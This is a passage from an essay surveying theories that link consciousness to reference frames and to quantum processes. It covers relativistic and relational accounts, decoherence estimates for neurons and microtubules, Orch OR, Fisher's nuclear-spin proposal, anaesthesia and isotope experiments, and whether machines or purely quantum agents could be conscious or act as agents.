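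Their main argument is modelled on Einstein's reasoning about gravity. A skydiver in free fall and an astronaut floating in deep space get the same results from every local experiment. If either of them lets go of a ball, for example, it floats alongside. Einstein inferred that the same laws of physics hold for both. Lahav and Neemeh imagine an artificial system called ALICE that has the same memories, representations and dynamics as Alice's mind, and they suppose at first that it has no experience. Their argument then goes as follows:

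1. Alice and ALICE make the same judgments and reports about their own experience.
2. So no measurement that they make of themselves can distinguish them.
3. So the same physical laws hold for both.
4. Experience has some physical explanation, so the laws that give Alice experience also give it to ALICE.
5. So ALICE is conscious after all.

Lahav and Neemeh extend this conclusion to every system that forms judgments about its own experience. They say the experience and the judgment are the same thing within the system's own frame. Alice's brain uses the judgment directly, but Bob's brain never learned to use her patterns, so he has to observe them through his senses. Alice also has to use her senses if she looks at a scan of her own brain while seeing an apple, so the scan looks to her like a brain rather than an apple.

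The argument is weak between steps 2 and 4. The skydiver and the astronaut agree about every local experiment, but Alice and ALICE agree only about their judgments and reports. A microscope would show cells in one and perhaps silicon chips in the other. The same laws also don't always produce the same results. The laws of magnetism apply to both iron and wood, but only the iron sticks to a magnet. Someone who believes in substrate-dependence can say that the laws of nature are the same everywhere and connect experience with living neurons.

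The comparison with velocity also allows for facts about consciousness that do not depend on the observer. Everyone, including the passengers, can agree that a train is moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track. In the same way, if Bob is conscious relative to himself, that is true for every observer, and Alice can know it. This is the fact that matters if he is in pain. The theory still has to explain why there is experience in Bob's frame but not in a thermostat's. Lahav and Neemeh leave the necessary and sufficient conditions for consciousness to future work.

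Lahav and Neemeh also say that experience only seems private, because Bob could in principle enter Alice's frame by giving his mind the same dynamics as hers. In *Evaluating the biological relevance of the relativistic theory of consciousness*, Kromer (2026) doubts that this will ever be possible. Bob's brain would have to reproduce everything that contributes to Alice's experience, including traces of her past, and his own memories might alter the result. If a machine replaced those memories too, the outcome would be a second Alice, and Bob would no longer be there to learn what her experience was like.

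### Frames built into living things

Chris Fields and Marcianò argued that observers can share a reference frame only if they already share one. Fields later proposed that awareness requires reference frames. In *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2021) start with any physical system and its surroundings, and assume that both have finite resources and are not entangled with each other. Everything that passes between the two then amounts to a finite series of answers to yes-or-no questions.

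These answers do not come already sorted into objects, so a system that perceives a box must contain some mechanism that distinguishes boxes from everything else. Fields and colleagues call this mechanism a quantum reference frame and conclude that a system can be aware of something only if it has a frame for it.

One of their examples is the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which contains a protein that exists in two chemical forms. Whether the ratio of the two forms is above or below a set level determines whether the bacterium swims straight or tumbles at random. The set level is the bacterium's frame. Fields and colleagues use such examples to predict what microbes cannot experience:

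- *E. coli* moves in three dimensions but has a frame only for the line from its front to its back, so it does not experience three-dimensional space.
- Swarms of another bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*, kill and eat other microbes. They seem to detect the prey and the edible parts with separate systems that do not communicate, so they cannot experience the killing as the cause of the meal.
- Every organism's genome records its evolutionary history, but the organism cannot read earlier versions of it. A microbe with no other way to track time may live in a "continuous present".

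These are reasonable limits, because a system is unlikely to be aware of a difference that has no effect on it. But having a frame may not be enough for awareness, since a thermostat also has a set level and few people think it feels the cold. Fields and colleagues do not try to explain what turns a frame into an experience. They regard the hard problem, the question of why physical processes produce experience at all, as "a set of intuitions to be overcome".

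Quantum physics also plays a smaller role than the name "quantum reference frame" suggests. Fields and colleagues argue that a cell has far too little energy to keep even its proteins in definite classical states at the scale of individual atoms, so it cannot process information entirely classically. But in their model the cell and its surroundings exchange ordinary bits. They also say that nobody can transmit a reference frame as a string of bits. This is true of a direction in space, but the level that controls the bacterium is a ratio between two amounts of protein, which is a pure number and can be sent as bits.

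### Why an agent finds herself at one time

The philosopher of physics Emily Adlam ties experience to a reference frame for a different reason. In general relativity, the coordinates that physicists assign to events have no physical meaning. The physical facts are relations, such as a pendulum having a certain speed when a clock reads a certain time. In *How Do We Observe Relational Observables?* (2024), Adlam points out that these relations are timeless. If a brain is in one state when its internal clock reads t₁ and in another when it reads t₂, both facts are always true. If experience depends on such facts, it is puzzling that people experience one moment at a time and not their whole lives at once.

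Adlam argues that an embodied agent must experience herself as located at a particular time because she makes decisions. If someone knows on Monday morning that on Tuesday she will eat a cake she baked on Monday, she cannot still be deciding whether to bake it. The more she knows about her later life, the fewer choices she has left, and if she knew all of it she could not deliberate at all. Adlam suggests that experience depends on the relations in the brain that link memories and sensations to decisions, not on the brain's state at an instant.

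These relations have to be inside the brain. If the usable part of someone's experience depended directly on her relation to an apple across the room, it would change the moment the apple burst into flames. She could then react before any light from the fire had reached her, which relativity forbids.

The cake example shows that an agent cannot know what she will choose while she is still deciding, but it doesn't rule out her knowing about future events that don't depend on her choices, such as next year's eclipses. It also explains why experience would have a present, but not why making decisions should involve experience. Adlam takes the conflict between knowledge and choice from the philosopher Jenann Ismael, whose example is a computer trying to predict its own actions, so a computer can face the same limit as a person.

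Some physicists also use the term "quantum reference frame" for a description of the world relative to a chosen physical system, and call this the system's "perspective". Adlam objects that such a description omits the system's own position and momentum. If Alice described the world this way as she walked across a room, she would describe herself as standing still while a table moved towards her. She could not represent herself as moving, so she could not plan the walk. Adlam says an agent needs a frame that includes her and identifies her as herself.

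### Facts that no impersonal description contains

The philosopher Christian List thinks that points of view cause a problem for physicalism, the view that everything is physical. In *The first-personal argument against physicalism* (2024), he reasons that first-personal facts do not supervene on third-personal ones, and that physical facts, as normally understood, are all third-personal. He concludes that some facts do not supervene on the physical facts.

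Suppose Ann is in pain and Ben is not. A complete impersonal description of the world would include both facts and would be the same for every reader. But the sentence "I am in pain" is true if Ann says it and false if Ben does, so the description alone does not determine whether the sentence is true.

This does not mean that the description leaves out part of the world. If it includes the fact that Ann is in pain, it also determines that "I am in pain" is true when Ann says it. Similarly, a street map can show every building in the city without a "you are here" marker. Lewis's two gods likewise knew everything about their world but lacked knowledge about themselves.

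The same reasoning would apply to "now" and "here". Some philosophers believe there is a further fact about which moment is present, but hardly anyone believes the same about which place is here. List could reply that pain is different because it exists only for the person who feels it. That may be right, but the argument would then depend on the nature of pain, not on the absence of the word "I" from impersonal descriptions. Perry's supermarket example made the problem of "I" famous, but his *Knowledge, Possibility, and Consciousness* (2001) defends physicalism against several well-known arguments.

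List (2022), in *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, treats first-personal facts as a basic part of reality. He proposes that each conscious subject has a separate first-personal world, and that all these worlds share a single third-personal one. (The theory is unrelated to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.) If Ann is in pain and Ben is comfortable, List doesn't have to say whose point of view is the real one, but he has to give up the idea that Ann's pain and Ben's comfort are features of the same world.

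### A robot with a clock and a gyroscope

Imagine a warehouse robot that has a clock, a gyroscope, cameras and a map marking its own position. It follows a trail of oil to find out which robot is leaking. It receives a message that the leak is coming from robot 7, but it keeps going until it checks its serial number and finds that it is robot 7. Then it stops and closes a valve.

The robot has the same kind of indexical information as Perry's shopper. The direction its gyroscope holds is non-fungible information. The robot also has the gap that List describes, because it could not work out which machine it was from a complete impersonal description of the warehouse. This gap exists whether or not the robot feels anything, so it cannot by itself be evidence of consciousness.

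The theories differ in whether they need quantum mechanics and in what their authors conclude about machines:

| | Does it need quantum mechanics? | What do the authors conclude about machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Sloman and Chrisley | No | Some robots would have qualia |
| Kleiner | No | Nothing, since researchers must choose at the outset which subjects to treat as conscious |
| Lahav and Neemeh | No | A machine is conscious if it forms judgments about its own experience |
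| Fields and colleagues | Yes, for its basic assumptions | The theory applies to synthetic systems as well as living ones |
| Adlam | No, although she extends it to quantum gravity | Nothing |
| List | No | The argument has no premise about machines |

Lahav and Neemeh would count the robot as conscious only if, besides its clock and gyroscope, it had software that forms judgments about its own experience. Nothing in their theory prevents engineers from writing that software. Kromer adds that an organism becomes aware of itself by comparing signals from its body with signals from its surroundings. The robot does a simple version of this when it compares signals from its oil tank with images from its cameras.

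Fields and colleagues say that a system needs an internal boundary to experience memories as its own, and the boundary between the robot's processor and its memory might qualify. But the theory may include too much, because Fields, Friston and colleagues (2022) argue in *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* that any quantum system can count as an observer if it remains distinguishable from its surroundings. That definition makes it hard to exclude the warehouse shelves. Adlam says that probably not every causal relation involves consciousness, and suggests that a measure of complexity might identify the ones that do. It is unclear whether the robot would meet that standard.

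A theory that ties experience to a reference frame can exclude the robot altogether only by adding a further premise, such as that consciousness requires living cells or a particular kind of quantum state.

Software that has no body can still have a physical frame. A chatbot has no gyroscope, but the computer it runs on has a clock, which is a physical frame for time. If engineers simulated the whole robot, its gyroscope would point in a direction only relative to the simulated warehouse. The simulated robot would then have no frame for directions in the real world, so according to Fields and colleagues it could not be aware of them, though it could still be aware of something else.

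### One viewpoint or two?

Suppose an engineer copies the robot's software and memory into a second robot of the same model. The first robot is facing north and has recorded that its charger is 40 degrees to its left. The second robot is facing east, so this record is wrong until it takes new readings. Until then, it has no information showing that the record is wrong, and Fields and colleagues predict that systems with internal memories cannot determine where those memories came from. The engineer copied the first robot's entire memory, but not the physical relation to the charger that made the record true.

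Each robot now uses "I" and "here" for itself and its location, and their cameras record different scenes, so they have two viewpoints in the ordinary sense. This is less obvious if the robots are in identical rooms and receive the same signals, so that their internal states always match.

Lahav and Neemeh discuss this situation directly and say that two such systems share a cognitive frame, so what it is like to be one is the same as what it is like to be the other. But each system can directly use only the representations at its own location, so there are two first-person frames. Fields and colleagues give a different reason for keeping the two apart. Each robot's surroundings include the other robot, so the two measure different environments and their frames cannot combine. In Sloman and Chrisley's account, each robot's private concepts refer to its own states, and it makes no sense to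 ask whether the two robots' experiences are the same.

If the robots are conscious, all three accounts fit Bostrom's view that two brains in the same state have two experiences.

Counting viewpoints is harder when the copies share a body. To detect faults, engineers sometimes run the same program on two processors at once, feeding both the same sensor readings. A robot built this way has one gyroscope, one set of wheels and one position, which suggests a single viewpoint. But the processors are a few centimetres apart, so Lahav and Neemeh's rule about location suggests two. They do not say how far apart two sets of components must be to count as separate systems, and parts of a single human brain are often further apart than the two processors.

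## Does the brain use quantum information?

Some theories of consciousness require particular kinds of quantum state in the brain. Georgiev, D'Ariano and Faggin identify experience with such states, and Aaronson's freebits would also have to act somewhere in the brain. Only experiments can show whether brains contain suitable states.

### What a quantum proposal has to show

Quantum mechanics governs every molecule in the brain and every transistor in a laptop, so a proposal about consciousness needs quantum states that do more than hold matter together. These states have to last long enough to influence a neuron, which takes up to a thousandth of a second to fire, and they have to change what neurons do and vary with what the person experiences. The quantum state of the electrons that bind a water molecule is very stable, but it doesn't meet the last requirement because it is the same in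 a waking brain, a sleeping brain and a glass of water.

Plants may use quantum effects to move energy during photosynthesis, and some birds may use them to sense the Earth's magnetic field. Ma and Wang (2026) point out in *Quantum theories of consciousness* that such cases show that quantum effects are useful to living things, but not that they help constitute experience.

### How long a superposition lasts in a neuron

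When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through its membrane. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated that about a million ions cross, each moving about 10 nanometres. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would therefore have a million ions in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell.

Anything that hits one of these ions moves off differently depending on where the ion was. At body temperature, a water molecule has a quantum wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres. This is so much smaller than the 10 nanometres between the ion's two positions that a single collision records which side the ion is on. For one ion, the first collision would come after about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. For a million ions, it would come a million times sooner, after about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Even without a collision, the electric force from a nearby ion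 would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

Neurons take at least a ten-thousandth of a second to fire, so the superposition would disappear about 10¹⁵ times too fast to matter. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, Tegmark's best-known critics, agree in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that superpositions of firing neurons are unlikely, and say that no current quantum theory of consciousness relies on them.

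### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

The best-known quantum theory of consciousness is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, proposed by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. It concerns microtubules, which are hollow tubes made of a protein called tubulin. They are about 25 nanometres across and help cells keep their shape and move materials around.

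Penrose started from Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent set of formal rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argues that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, and that human understanding therefore cannot be a computation. A common reply is that mathematicians might be following rules that they cannot prove to be consistent. Penrose then looked for a physical process that no computer could reproduce, and chose the collapse of the wave function, in which a superposition gives way to one definite outcome.

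Physicists disagree about whether collapse is a real event. Penrose thinks it is, and that it happens without any observer. Vaughan (2021), in *Quantum Information and the Mind-Body Problem*, explains the idea. Mass curves space and time, so a mass in a superposition of two places would correspond to two incompatible geometries at once. Penrose proposes that such a superposition is unstable and lasts for about

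t = ħ/E,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is the gravitational energy associated with separating the two versions of the mass. According to Orch OR, a collapse of this kind in the brain's microtubules is a moment of experience.

The energy E grows with the number of proteins in the superposition, so larger superpositions collapse sooner. Hagan and colleagues calculate that a superposition of a billion tubulins would collapse after half a second. Hameroff and Penrose associate consciousness with a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second, and matching it with 40 collapses a second would take 20 times as many tubulins. Since 2014 they have also considered ten million collapses a second. Each superposition would then need to last only 10⁻⁷ seconds but include about 10¹⁵ tubulins, as many as ten million neurons contain. Perception is much slower, so they suggest that microtubule vibrations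 at slightly different frequencies produce slow beats, as two nearly matching musical notes do.

Orch OR does not depend on the no-cloning theorem. It rules out consciousness in ordinary computers because Penrose thinks no computation can reproduce what happens in a collapse. The result of a collapse could in principle be copied, since each tubulin then has a definite shape and a machine could record and reproduce all the shapes. Vaughan adds that objective collapse destroys information, while theorems such as no-cloning imply that information is conserved. Someone who accepts Orch OR and also believes that minds cannot be copied therefore needs a separate argument, perhaps that experience depends on the superposition before it collapses.

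### The dispute about microtubules

Tegmark also estimated how long a superposition would last in a microtubule. He considered a kink, a small region of electric charge that moves along the tube, in a superposition of two positions. The nearest ion outside the tube would feel a slightly different force depending on where the kink was, and would destroy the superposition in a time of about

τ = a³√(mkT) / (Ngq²s).

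Here a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass, T is the temperature, N is the number of elementary charges in the kink and s is the distance between the kink's two positions. k is Boltzmann's constant, g is the constant in Coulomb's law and q is the charge of an electron. With about a thousand charges, and with a and s both roughly equal to the tube's diameter of 24 nanometres, the time is about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

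Hagan and colleagues object that Orch OR does not involve moving kinks. It involves tubulins that are each in a superposition of two shapes. They make three main changes to the calculation:

- They reduce s from 24 nanometres to a few femtometres, the size of an atomic nucleus. This alone makes the time about ten million times longer.
- They replace the kink's charge with tubulin's electric dipole moment, because the positive and negative charges around the protein largely cancel.
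- They allow for the surrounding water and protein, which weaken electric forces by a factor of at least ten.

The result is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds.

Most of the disagreement is about the distance s. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, put distances like Tegmark's into Hagan and colleagues' formula and got a decoherence time of about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. Hagan and colleagues chose a few femtometres because moving a nucleus that far separates it completely from its original position. But they also describe tubulin's change of shape as moving its mass by about a tenth of the radius of one of its two halves, or roughly 0.2 nanometres, which is tens of thousands of times further. If the two shapes in the superposition differ by that much, the decoherence time falls in proportion, to a few billionths of a second or less.

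How long a superposition lasts also depends on the number of proteins in it. Hagan and colleagues use the dipole moment of a single tubulin, but Orch OR needs at least a billion tubulins in one superposition. If the surroundings disturb each protein separately, a superposition of a billion lasts about a billionth as long as a superposition of one, for the same reason that a million ions decohere faster than one.

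Hagan and colleagues therefore also rely on shielding. The protein actin can form a gel around bundles of microtubules, and they suggest that this gel keeps the nearby water ordered. They calculate that a superposition could last between a hundredth and a tenth of a second if this pushed the nearest disturbing ion ten times further away. They add that a supply of energy might protect the quantum state, as it does in a laser, and that the spiral arrangement of tubulins might allow error correction. Each of these possible mechanisms would need direct evidence from living cells.

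Another objection to Tegmark is that superpositions last longer at higher temperatures in his formula, whereas experimenters usually have to cool quantum systems to protect them. Rosa and Faber attribute this temperature dependence to an approximation that treats the outside ion as having a fairly definite position. The approximation fails near absolute zero, where they derive a different formula, so the objection does not undermine the estimate at body temperature.

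Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, model the inside of a microtubule as a cavity that traps electromagnetic waves, and estimate that quantum coherence lasts about 10⁻⁶ seconds. This would be long enough for the fastest version of Orch OR, but is about a hundred times shorter than the quickest firing of a neuron. They propose testing the model by measuring how microtubules interact with light. Such measurements would be more useful than further calculations, because the calculated times depend so much on the assumptions.

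### Looking for collapse underground

Lajos Diósi developed a detailed theory of gravity-related collapse with a formula similar to Penrose's. In it, collapse jostles particles at random, which should make charged particles give off faint radiation. In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021) looked for this radiation with a germanium detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, where about 1,400 metres of rock block most cosmic rays. After about two months, they had recorded far less radiation than the simplest version of the theory predicts.

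The predicted amount depends on how widely each nucleus's mass is spread out. The simplest version gives a spread of about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres for the germanium crystal, but the measurements require at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

This is a particular problem for Orch OR. If a nucleus's mass is spread over a region that large, moving it a few femtometres hardly changes where the mass is, and E falls by a factor of roughly a trillion. Forty collapses a second would then require about 10²² tubulins, but the whole brain has only about 10¹⁹. Moving the nuclei further apart would restore much of the energy but would also speed up decoherence. Derakhshani and colleagues (2022), who compared the Gran Sasso result with Orch OR, judged the theory highly implausible when it relies on this simplest form of collapse.

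Penrose's formula gives the time until collapse but does not describe the process, so it leaves open whether collapse produces radiation. If it produces none, the experiment does not test his proposal.

### Anaesthetics and microtubules

Anaesthetics offer a different kind of test, because they remove consciousness while much of the brain keeps working. The more easily an anaesthetic gas dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025) links this pattern to oily pockets inside tubulin, where anaesthetics might disrupt quantum states.

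Some experiments show that anaesthetics affect microtubules outside the body. When light excites an amino acid called tryptophan in a microtubule, the energy can pass to other tryptophans nearby. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports measurements by Kalra and colleagues, who found that the energy typically travelled 6.6 nanometres. The anaesthetic etomidate reduced this to 5.6 nanometres, and isoflurane reduced it to 5.8. Even without an anaesthetic, the energy travelled less than the length of one tubulin, which is 8 nanometres. The microtubules were in solution, so the result does not show that energy moves this way in a living brain or that this movement matters to consciousness.

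In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly exposed eight male rats to 4% isoflurane. They timed how long each rat took to lose its righting reflex, which turns it over when it is placed on its back. After several sessions, they injected the rats with epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and continued testing them for up to 22 days. The researchers who timed the rats did not know when the rats had received the drug.

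The rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex after receiving the drug (p = 0.0016), and seven of the eight took longer on average. However, every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so the rats might have developed a tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most 40 seconds of the increase. When they removed eight unusual measurements, the difference remained statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval was 13 to 43 seconds, and their estimate of tolerance could account for nearly all of that range.

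Four other rats never received the drug, but their times also rose by 69 seconds over about 70 days of repeated sessions. The comparison is not exact, because these rats were older and had a different schedule. Times in the main group had also fallen slightly before the drug. A better test would give half the rats the drug and half a dummy injection, on the same schedule.

Other studies point in the same direction. Ma and Wang report that a 2025 study in mice broadly replicated the effect using different drugs that act on microtubules. In *Conscious active inference II* (2025), Wiest, whose laboratory carried out the rat experiment, calls the mouse result a dramatic confirmation. Weaker evidence comes from cancer patients who had taken microtubule-stabilising drugs before breast surgery. Khan and colleagues note that these patients' blood pressure rose more when surgeons made an incision,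 and that they needed more opioids but not significantly more anaesthetic.

The mouse study makes it more likely that microtubules affect how anaesthetics work. But microtubules also carry materials that neurons need to communicate. A drug that alters this transport could change a rat's response to isoflurane without involving any quantum state. Khan and colleagues accept that a classical explanation is possible.

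Isoflurane acts on many other parts of a cell. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) describes mice in which a change to a single amino acid in a calcium channel prevents isoflurane from activating the channel. These mice were more resistant to the anaesthetic. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) reviews evidence that isoflurane reduces the energy supply at connections between neurons by interfering with mitochondria. It concludes that no single mitochondrial mechanism has been shown to explain all anaesthetics. Isoflurane may work in several ways at once, and neither of these mechanisms requires a long-lived superposition.

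### Fisher's nuclear spins

The physicist Matthew Fisher avoids much of the decoherence problem by proposing that the brain stores quantum information in atomic nuclei. A phosphorus nucleus has a spin with two basic states, so it can act as a qubit. Electric forces from passing ions do not affect this spin directly, and the magnetic forces that do are weak.

In Fisher's proposal, as Ma and Wang describe it, a chemical reaction produces phosphate groups whose phosphorus spins are entangled. The phosphates join with calcium to form Posner molecules, which are clusters of nine calcium ions and six phosphates. Entangled Posner molecules then enter different neurons. Whether they bind and break apart depends on their spins. When they do, they release calcium, which makes the neurons release neurotransmitters. Entanglement could therefore coordinate the activity of neurons that are far apart.

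The proposal works only if the spins stay entangled while the molecules travel between cells. Fisher suggested they might stay entangled for many hours. Player and Hore (2018), in *Posner qubits*, calculated an upper limit of 37 minutes under ideal conditions and argued that the true time was probably much shorter. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The biological qubit*, simulated less symmetrical and more realistic Posner molecules. They found that entanglement between these molecules lasted less than a second, but that smaller clusters, with four phosphates instead of six, preserved it for hundreds of seconds. The proposal might be revised to use the smaller clusters, but nobody has observed entangled nuclear spins in either kind of cluster, in a brain or a test tube.

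### Experiments with isotopes

Isotopes of an element have almost identical chemistry but can have different nuclear spins, so swapping one for another is a natural way to look for an effect of spin. In 2018 Li and colleagues anaesthetised mice with four isotopes of xenon. Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues (2021), in *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, give the concentration at which the mice typically lost their righting reflex:

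| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 70% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 72% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 99% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 105% |

A concentration above 100% corresponds to more than one atmosphere of xenon. The isotopes with spin were about 30% less potent than those without. Mass is unlikely to explain this, because xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ in mass by less than 1% but differ greatly in potency. In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) regard the result as a promising starting point for further experiments, but say it still needs confirmation.

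Spin could have an effect without Posner molecules. Smith and colleagues explain the xenon result with radical pairs, which are two molecules that each have an unpaired electron. The electrons' spins start out correlated, and a nearby nuclear spin can change how that correlation develops and so affect which chemical products form. This is a quantum effect, but the brain does not need to store a quantum state to use the result, because the products are ordinary molecules.

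Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, has two stable isotopes with different spins. Ma and Wang cite a 2020 study in which the isotopes had different effects on hyperactive animals. But the isotopes also differ in mass by about a sixth, so spin is not the only possible cause. *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity* (2025) describes evidence that the isotopes change how much calcium mitochondria can store, but finds no demonstrated link between this change and signalling between neurons. It adds that nobody has compared the isotopes in a clinical trial. Mouhamed, Al-Khalili and Sacchi (2026), in *Lithium isotope effects and magnetic interactions in flavin–ascorbyl radical pairs*, calculate that radical pairs could explain lithium's isotope effects too.

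One experiment with calcium counts against Fisher's proposal. Ma and Wang report that Chen and colleagues (2020) deepened anaesthesia in mice by lowering the calcium in their brains, then injected either calcium-40, which has no nuclear spin, or calcium-43, which does. Both reversed the effect, with no significant difference between them. If spins in Posner molecules helped to maintain consciousness, calcium-43 should have interfered with them. The evidence is not conclusive, because the injected calcium would have mixed with ordinary calcium already in the brain and might have entered only some of the Posner molecules.

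Kerskens and López-Pérez (2022) base a different claim on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They scanned people with a sequence designed to suppress ordinary signals and found a signal that followed the heartbeat. They argue that only entanglement between nuclear spins in the brain's water could produce it, and that some other quantum process in the brain must have caused the entanglement. According to Ma and Wang, critics suspect that blood flow and the brain's slight movement with each heartbeat produce the signal. By April 2026, no independent group had published a replication.

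### Quantum effects, consciousness and copying

These experiments bear on three separate claims: that brain tissue shows quantum effects beyond ordinary chemistry, that these effects influence consciousness, and that consciousness depends on quantum information nobody can copy.

The first claim has good evidence in isolated material. Besides the energy transfer that Kalra and colleagues measured, Ma and Wang describe experiments in which large networks of tryptophan in microtubules emitted ultraviolet light collectively, an effect called superradiance. No one knows whether anything similar plays a role in a living brain.

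The xenon experiments provide the most direct evidence for the second claim, because the isotopes differ little except in their nuclear spin. If other laboratories repeat the result, it will be hard to deny that spin affects anaesthesia. The drug experiments with microtubules provide weaker evidence, because the drugs also have ordinary chemical effects.

No experiment has shown that the third claim is true, and replicating the xenon result would not do so either. An isotope's identity is classical information. Li and colleagues knew which isotope each mouse was breathing, and anyone could repeat the experiment with the same isotopes. To support the third claim, researchers would have to change a quantum state in the brain without changing any classical feature, and find that the person's experience changed. They would also have to show that the two states overlapped without being identical,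 because a machine can copy orthogonal states.

### The argument from robustness

Another general reason to doubt that experience depends on an exact quantum state is that the brain's physical state can change without a noticeable change in experience, memory or personality. Collisions change the state of the brain's molecules trillions of times a second, but a person can look at a red wall for a minute and notice no difference. Brain cells replace most of their proteins within weeks, but the person keeps her memories. For some heart operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, but the patient can wake up with the same memories and personality.

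If experience depends on the exact quantum state at each moment, but different states in a series happen to produce similar experiences, then many different states would be good enough for the same experience. A copier would need to produce only one of them, which the no-cloning theorem does not forbid.

The features of the brain that survive this disturbance also tend to be easy to copy. When a neuron fires, it leaves traces in the surrounding ions, in neighbouring cells and in the electric field outside the skull. These traces are in effect many copies of the fact that it fired. Decoherence destroys superpositions of firing and not firing, but a machine can still record which of the two occurred.

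MRI provides a test of Fisher's proposal. To form an image, a scanner makes its magnetic field slightly stronger in some places than in others. With a typical gradient of 10 millitesla per metre, phosphorus nuclei one millimetre apart turn at rates that differ by about 170 revolutions a second. This difference would change an entangled singlet into a different state within about three milliseconds, yet people in scanners stay conscious and can answer questions. Fisher could reply that scanners often reverse the gradient, which undoes part of the change. He could also reply that nuclear spins have only a subtle influence, but that would not make consciousness depend on them.

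Defenders of quantum theories can answer that most of the brain is noisy but a few parts are protected, which is possible in principle. A quantum computer with error correction spreads one qubit's state across many physical qubits, so the state can survive when some of them fail. A mind's ability to survive noise and the replacement of molecules therefore does not prove that the mind is classical. But the computer must detect and correct errors faster than they accumulate, and nobody has found a mechanism in the brain that does this for quantum states.

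A protected quantum system could stay isolated while it processed information and communicate with neurons only at the end, as a quantum computer does. Tegmark argues that protection would not help, because the system would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons, but by then it could have finished processing. Hagan and colleagues propose a similar process, in which the actin gel isolates microtubules during a computation and then dissolves so that they can interact with the rest of the cell. The neurons would still receive only a classical result. If experience depended on the protected state, the person could report no more about that state than the result contained.

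Amplification is another possible exception. Retinal cells can respond to a single photon, so a microscopic event can sometimes affect what a person sees or does. But amplification produces many records of one outcome. It could make someone's behaviour impossible to predict, as Aaronson suggests, without preserving the original quantum state or making experience depend on it.

The physicist Henry Stapp accepts that decoherence affects the brain strongly. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark's paper of the same title, he says he designed his theory so that decoherence would not prevent thoughts from influencing the brain, and that the theory does not use the kind of quantum effects that quantum computers need. Such a theory can be consistent with Tegmark's calculations, but for the same reason it doesn't support the idea that the brain stores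 quantum information that nobody can copy.

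## Can a mind work with information it cannot copy?

If the brain protected a quantum state that nobody could copy, the no-cloning theorem would also prevent one part of the brain from passing a copy of the state to another. Much of what minds do seems to need such internal copying. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Emily Adlam, Kelvin McQueen and Mordecai Waegell argue that a purely quantum system therefore could not make decisions as people do.

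By "purely quantum" they mean a system that evolves unitarily, without decoherence or collapse. In their account, an agent must be able to do three things:

1. Build a model of the world, including its own place in it.
2. Use the model to work out the likely results of different actions.
3. Reliably carry out the action with the best expected result.

Their example is a choice between walking to campus and taking the bus. Suppose the chance of rain is 80%, getting wet is worth −10 and the exercise is worth 5. Walking is then worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. To compare this with taking the bus, the person needs to do a second calculation from the same information. When a computer reuses information, each calculation works on its own copy, although this is so easy that people don't usually think of it as copying. A neural network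 also copies information when it feeds one unit's value into several units in the next layer.

An agent could avoid the comparison by storing a table that lists the right action for every situation. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell accept that a purely quantum system could perform a single calculation of this sort, but in a complex world the table would need far too many entries.

### Taking in the world

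An agent cannot copy an unknown quantum state from its surroundings, but it can take the whole state. Brodutch, Lupu-Gladstein and colleagues (2020), in *Do qubits dream of entangled sheep?*, describe an agent with a quantum memory that swaps states with the system it is observing:

|ψ⟩|0⟩ → |0⟩|ψ⟩.

The system comes first and the memory second. Afterwards the memory holds the complete state, and the system keeps no trace of it.

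In *Information gain and measurement disturbance for quantum agents* (2024), Pang, Lupu-Gladstein and colleagues carried out a similar operation on single photons, using a photon's path and its polarisation as the two qubits. When the qubits interacted as in an ordinary measurement, the memory gained information about only one of three incompatible properties of the system. With the swap-like operation, it gained information about all three. No one could have extracted all of this as classical information, but an agent could have used it in further quantum processing.

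Swapping is still a poor way to build a model of the world, because moving a state into the agent's memory removes it from the surroundings. The agent would hold the complete state but have no information about what was left to act on. The model would be useful only if the surroundings contained other systems in the same state, which Adlam, McQueen and Waegell think is unrealistic but allow for the sake of argument.

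### Comparing two options

Suppose the agent has one stored qubit in an unknown state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, and knows that a qubit outside is in the same state. It wants to put the outside qubit in the state |0⟩, and can either leave it alone or apply the Hadamard operation. Before choosing, it tries both options on the stored qubit.

To evaluate leaving the qubit alone, the agent applies a CNOT to the stored qubit and a blank one, which serves as a record:

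(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)|0⟩ → a|00⟩ + b|11⟩.

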